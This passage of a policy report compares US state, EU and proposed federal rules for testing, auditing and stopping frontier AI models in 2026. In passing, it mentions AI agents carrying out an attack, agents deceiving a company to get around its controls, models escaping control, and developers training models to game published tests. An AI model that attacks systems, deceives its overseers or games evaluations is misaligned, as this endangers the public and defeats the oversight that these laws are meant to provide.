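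The rules on reporting incidents are also narrow. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack met that standard. SB 1047 would have set a simpler one, requiring a report within 72 hours when a model did something no user had asked for and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

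### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the version that the legislature passed in 2025 because it prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The legislature has since replaced that version with one much closer to California's law, with the same definition of catastrophic risk, including the limited cyber clause, and the same requirement to publish a report by the time of release.

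New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's SB 53 in a few ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, and they have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can consider further reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

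New York also bars a large developer from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers information such as the company's owners, addresses and contact details, but not the safety of any model. A company renews it every two years, not for each release.

Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits of frontier developers. It became the first state to do so when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements do not apply until January 2028. It covers the same companies and harms as the other two laws.

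Each year, an auditor will examine whether a company has substantially followed the law, including its own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The company may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on a favourable result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. That rule would not necessarily exclude a consulting firm that sells other services to the same company.

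These audits address one of the main criticisms of SB 53, that nobody checks whether companies keep their promises. But an auditor could still truthfully report that a company had followed its framework when that framework required hardly any testing. The law also does not require the auditor to test the model, and an annual audit could easily happen months after a release.

The industry has opposed such checks elsewhere. CSIS found that early versions of RAISE required outside evaluation, as did SB 53 for part of the summer of 2025, but legislators removed the requirement from both bills.

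California added two more laws on outside checks in 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. In their original 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection in lawsuits for developers that voluntarily sought certification, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Those versions could have made outside checks more common or more trustworthy, but neither would have required developers to test a model before release.

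### What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk, and officials can also designate smaller models. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted about fifteen models above only the European threshold and three above both. Developers rarely publish how much computation they used, so the real numbers are probably larger.

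Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Unlike the American state laws, the Act requires testing regardless of a company's own policy. It leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has refused, so it must show in another way that it complies.

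The Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control.

Its description of cyber risk includes making attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers misuse. The next table compares the three approaches, assuming the harm is large enough to count under each.

| What the model does | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | EU Code |
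|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a person expert help with a biological weapon | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Gives a person precise instructions for attacking a power grid | Covered | Apparently not | Covered |
| Attacks a power grid with nobody supervising | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Manipulates people on a large scale | Probably not | No | Covered |

The Code also deals with some of the reasons tests miss dangers. Kodama and Chen explain that testers should have enough computing power, staff and access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release. Besides using their own staff, companies should use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

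Both exceptions are understandable, but they could weaken the rule. A developer has an incentive to describe its new model as similar to the last one, and even a modest improvement can matter a great deal in hacking. There may also be a shortage of people who can test for biological weapons. Still, the Code makes outside evaluation the normal practice and requires a company to justify an exception.

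Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory must write a report that describes its tests, the remaining risks and its reasons for thinking them acceptable. It must give the report to the European AI Office, the body that supervises these models, by the time of release. If it has acted in good faith and supplied an interim version, it can take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full report. Release does not require the Office's approval or a waiting period.

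European regulators have had the power to enforce these rules since August 2026. They can demand access to a model, test it themselves, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, though withdrawal is much less useful against open-weight models. They can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, which is more than many delays would cost.

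### Who must publish, test or get permission?

Britain has no law that requires frontier developers to test models before release, so UK AISI needs the companies' agreement to examine them. China comes closest to pre-approval. Its public AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, though these checks focus heavily on forbidden content.

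The table shows the duties in the American and European measures. An audit here is an outside check of a company's compliance and may not include testing the model.

| Measure | Publish a safety policy | Test before release | Be audited | Obtain pre-approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Yearly | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Only as the company's policy promises | No | No |
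| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Only as the company's policy promises | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028 | Only as the company's policy promises | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | A summary, where needed to reduce risk | Yes | No, but the Code normally requires outside testing | No |

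## Why has the United States no federal testing requirement, and what is proposed?

The United States has no federal testing requirement because Congress has never passed one and President Trump prefers voluntary tests. Presidents have made policy by executive order instead, and a successor can cancel an order in a day. Members of Congress and AI companies have put forward several plans. The plans differ on who should test models, who may stop a release and whether federal rules should replace state ones.

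### From a reporting duty to voluntary testing

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety test results to the government, but it did not require them to pass a test or wait for a response before release. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

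Some voluntary testing continued. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had given the Commerce Department access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public information about the tests. Congress has also not formally authorised CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A future administration could presumably close CAISI without a vote in Congress.

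### What Mythos changed

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the administration spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and mostly tried to override state safety laws. He says officials' statements and actions changed remarkably after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners", which the government helps to select. This resembles Project Glasswing, in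 which Anthropic gave selected defenders a head start.

The order makes sense as a response to hacking. The NSA breaks into and defends computer systems, so it is well placed to judge a model's hacking skill, and defenders can use a few extra weeks to fix flaws. But the order does little about biological weapons, because it would not cover a model that gave excellent laboratory advice but was poor at hacking.

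The order also states that its testing section does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot rely on that section to impose such a requirement, but Congress could still pass one.

Because of Mythos, the administration wants officials to examine some models early, but it does not think companies should have to allow this. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation", and the Associated Press reports that Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as a driver of the stock market. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary scheme could fail if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. The order provides no new money.

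In September Trump responded to growing alarm about AI with another voluntary arrangement. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. A company could ignore the accord without breaking the law. The Associated Press reports that the accord leaves room for later regulation.

### How Washington stopped two models without a testing law

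In June 2026 federal export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are an awkward way to handle a model that might also be dangerous when Americans use it. A company with customers worldwide may have to withdraw a model from everyone to be sure of complying. If the models had earned $10 million a day, as in the earlier example, a three-week suspension would have cost about $210 million.

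The government can already stop a model, at least when the developer is an American company. A testing law could add rules about what evidence officials need, how long an order lasts and how a company can challenge it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Outsiders cannot easily check this claim because the government's benchmark is classified.

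The lack of public criteria also makes it hard to rule out political motives. The administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the suspension. Safety was also a plausible reason, since the Congressional Research Service describes the affected model as having advanced cyber capabilities. Either way, other developers may now find it harder to refuse "voluntary" access.

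### The main proposals

The table compares six proposals. Three of them have no published bill text, so their details could change.

| Proposal | Applies to | Who tests or checks | Main dangers | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Loss of control, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, harm to jobs and liberties | Nobody because of a bad result, but developers must take part before release |
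| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developers, auditors and licensed private evaluators | Weapons, unsupervised attacks, loss of control | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | The most advanced models | Disputed | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear ones | The government, subject to a court challenge |
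| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The largest developers | Developers and registered private evaluators | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | Models covered by Commerce Department rules | NSA | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The NSA, through its recommendations, unless it misses its deadline |
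| Jacobs–Maloy–Beyer outline, November 2026 | Frontier models | Outside evaluators | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | The government, in an emergency |

### Who should run the tests?

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. Developers would have to hand over a model's code, training data and parameters on request. Testers would include red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Anyone who released a model, including an open-weight one, without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

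A bad result would not by itself block a release. The Energy Department would report the risks to the developer, recommend ways to contain them, and propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, with options that include nationalisation. Collecting evidence first fits the sponsors' main worry, that AI could surpass people in most fields and escape their control, because nobody yet knows what a safe score would be for that danger. The department is a reasonable choice because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and have secure buildings and scientists with security clearances.

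However, the bill defines loss of control so broadly that it includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe an ordinary software error. Its computing threshold is also hard to change, because Congress would have to approve a new definition. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes at least every two years as models' dangerous abilities developed.

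The American AI Security Act, proposed by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the NSA 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would also review a model again if its developer substantially changed it. If delay costs a developer $10 million a day, a 60-day wait would cost $600 million.

This proposal is the one most clearly designed to prevent misuse, because the review comes before release and the NSA can use secret knowledge of attackers' aims. But the NSA would probably need help from other laboratories to judge biological risks. It also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign systems and could benefit from a model that finds new flaws. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely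 available to their staff, so the government would be a customer for the models it tests.

A review before release would also have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals better with unreleased models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would have ongoing access to the company's staff and systems, examine its internal use of models, and report at least every six months.

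Those reports are not tied to releases, so a company could release several models between them. But every frontier developer would have to publish any risk assessments made under its safety framework by the time it released a model. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for large developers' frameworks, so a large company could not write a framework that promises almost no testing, which California allows.

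The evaluator would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a sensible aim, but it would be very hard to estimate both the value of a new model and the chance of a disaster. An optimistic forecast of medical discoveries could justify a lot of danger. The evaluator would also be immune from most lawsuits if a disaster followed. This would protect honest evaluators from ruin, but the main penalty for careless work would then be losing their licence.

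ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should test first, because there is no independent private market for testing yet, and gradually hand over the work if one develops. Testing under the FRONTIER Act could take 18 months to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the biggest developers would then have up to a year after it licensed the first available evaluator to hire one. In 18 months, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, the faster of UK AISI's two estimates.

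The choice of tester also divided the Senate negotiators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Klobuchar, a Democrat, insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill within a week, but four days later there was still no public text.

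### When could the government stop a model?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm would have to exceed the same thresholds as in California, and the order could cover development and internal use as well as release. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
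2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order after making a written finding of danger. It lasts 90 days and is renewable if the Secretary makes a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C.

A model could stay suspended for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to 10 years in prison. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes.

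The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers most of what California's cyber clause leaves out, because it includes a model's help with a "cyber weapon".

The emergency process would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make another suspension like the one in June harder, but might not prevent it, because the government could give a different reason for using export controls, such as keeping a technology from a foreign rival.

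Anthropic's draft would restrict officials more. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and no other agency could suspend it, CNA reports. The judge could act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm. Requiring a judge's approval is a good safeguard against political punishment of developers. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, since the government had stopped the company's models four months before the draft became public.

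The word "imminent" is a problem in both proposals if the aim is to prevent misuse. If a test found that a model could help a trained scientist cause an epidemic, that would be a strong reason to delay the release. But nobody may yet be planning an attack, so the Commerce Department might struggle to show that mass harm is imminent. Emergency powers are better suited to an AI agent that is already attacking other computers. Gottheimer's bill avoids this problem because it bases action on the findings of the NSA's review and does not require an emergency.

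Amodei's 30 November outline goes further than the draft in some ways. Common Dreams reports that he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

Other lawmakers have focused on the danger of losing control of AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill would help against a company's own agents, but not against open-weight models that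 other people have downloaded.

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington would go as far as requiring federal approval before high-risk AI systems are released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that developers would first have to show in isolated government facilities that these systems were safe. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress to approve their right to operate. This would give officials much more control, but a dispute in Congress could then decide whether a company was allowed to operate.

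### Should federal law replace state law?

Companies and many Republicans want one national standard instead of separate state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the United States should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

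Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its broad override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, has a narrower override with no expiry date, covering state rules on catastrophic risk that require disclosure, outside checks or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets.

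States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, so California's public nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive. But the override would take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish the safety frameworks that the Act requires. Unless Congress fixed this, companies might spend several months with no state or federal rules on these frameworks.

The patchwork argument is currently fairly weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws cover the same companies and define catastrophic risk in the same way. It would be stronger if many states required different tests. But state laws are the only binding American rules written specifically for these risks, and a permanent override would stop states from responding if Congress passed a weak law and never updated it.

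Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer would let states set stricter rules than their proposed federal law, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts rules that states have already developed. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law", and its own draft of a federal law would override some state laws.

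### Secrecy and competition with China

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and a developer might train its model to do well on the published questions without making it safer. But if the threshold itself is secret, the public cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally. The executive order lets officials share results with developers "as appropriate", so even the companies are not guaranteed an explanation.

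The FRONTIER Act is meant to balance these concerns. Companies would publish redacted versions of their evaluators' reports, and the Commerce Secretary would publish final orders. The Secretary would not have to publish provisional orders, though congressional committees would get a copy within three days. The public might not learn for weeks why a model had become unavailable.

Opponents of federal mandates also worry about losing ground to China. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the White House raised this concern during the debate over the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, warning that heavy regulation could slow innovation. The delay to American companies would depend on how the testing requirement is designed. A 30-day review is much shorter than the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier in hacking, which UK AISI estimates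 at four to seven months, and a company could keep developing its next model during the review. An open-ended wait for permission would carry a much greater risk of losing ground.

MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer has proposed a separate bill to keep government devices free of models that Chinese developers have already published. The bill might protect federal computers from flaws hidden in those models, but it would not stop criminals from using the models.

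### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes even if every Democrat voted in favor. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) explains that overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats would therefore need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 Republican representatives.

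Some Republicans already support binding rules, as Hawley's and Lawler's bills show. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. But voting to override the president would be much harder for Republicans than co-sponsoring a bill.

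The dispute over state law could make that support harder to win. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her version would probably appeal to more Democrats, but it would give up much of what Republicans wanted in return for federal safety duties. Democrats have gained full control of six more state governments, and if those states pass stricter laws, companies may be more willing to accept strong federal rules in exchange for a single standard.

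Congress could also attach testing rules to a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Lawmakers from both parties were already trying to use that bill to restrict chip exports to China. But a short testing clause might leave officials to decide who does the tests and what happens after a bad result.

Democrats don't all want the same law either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed bill and the law that followed it, wants independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them. In early December, the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.
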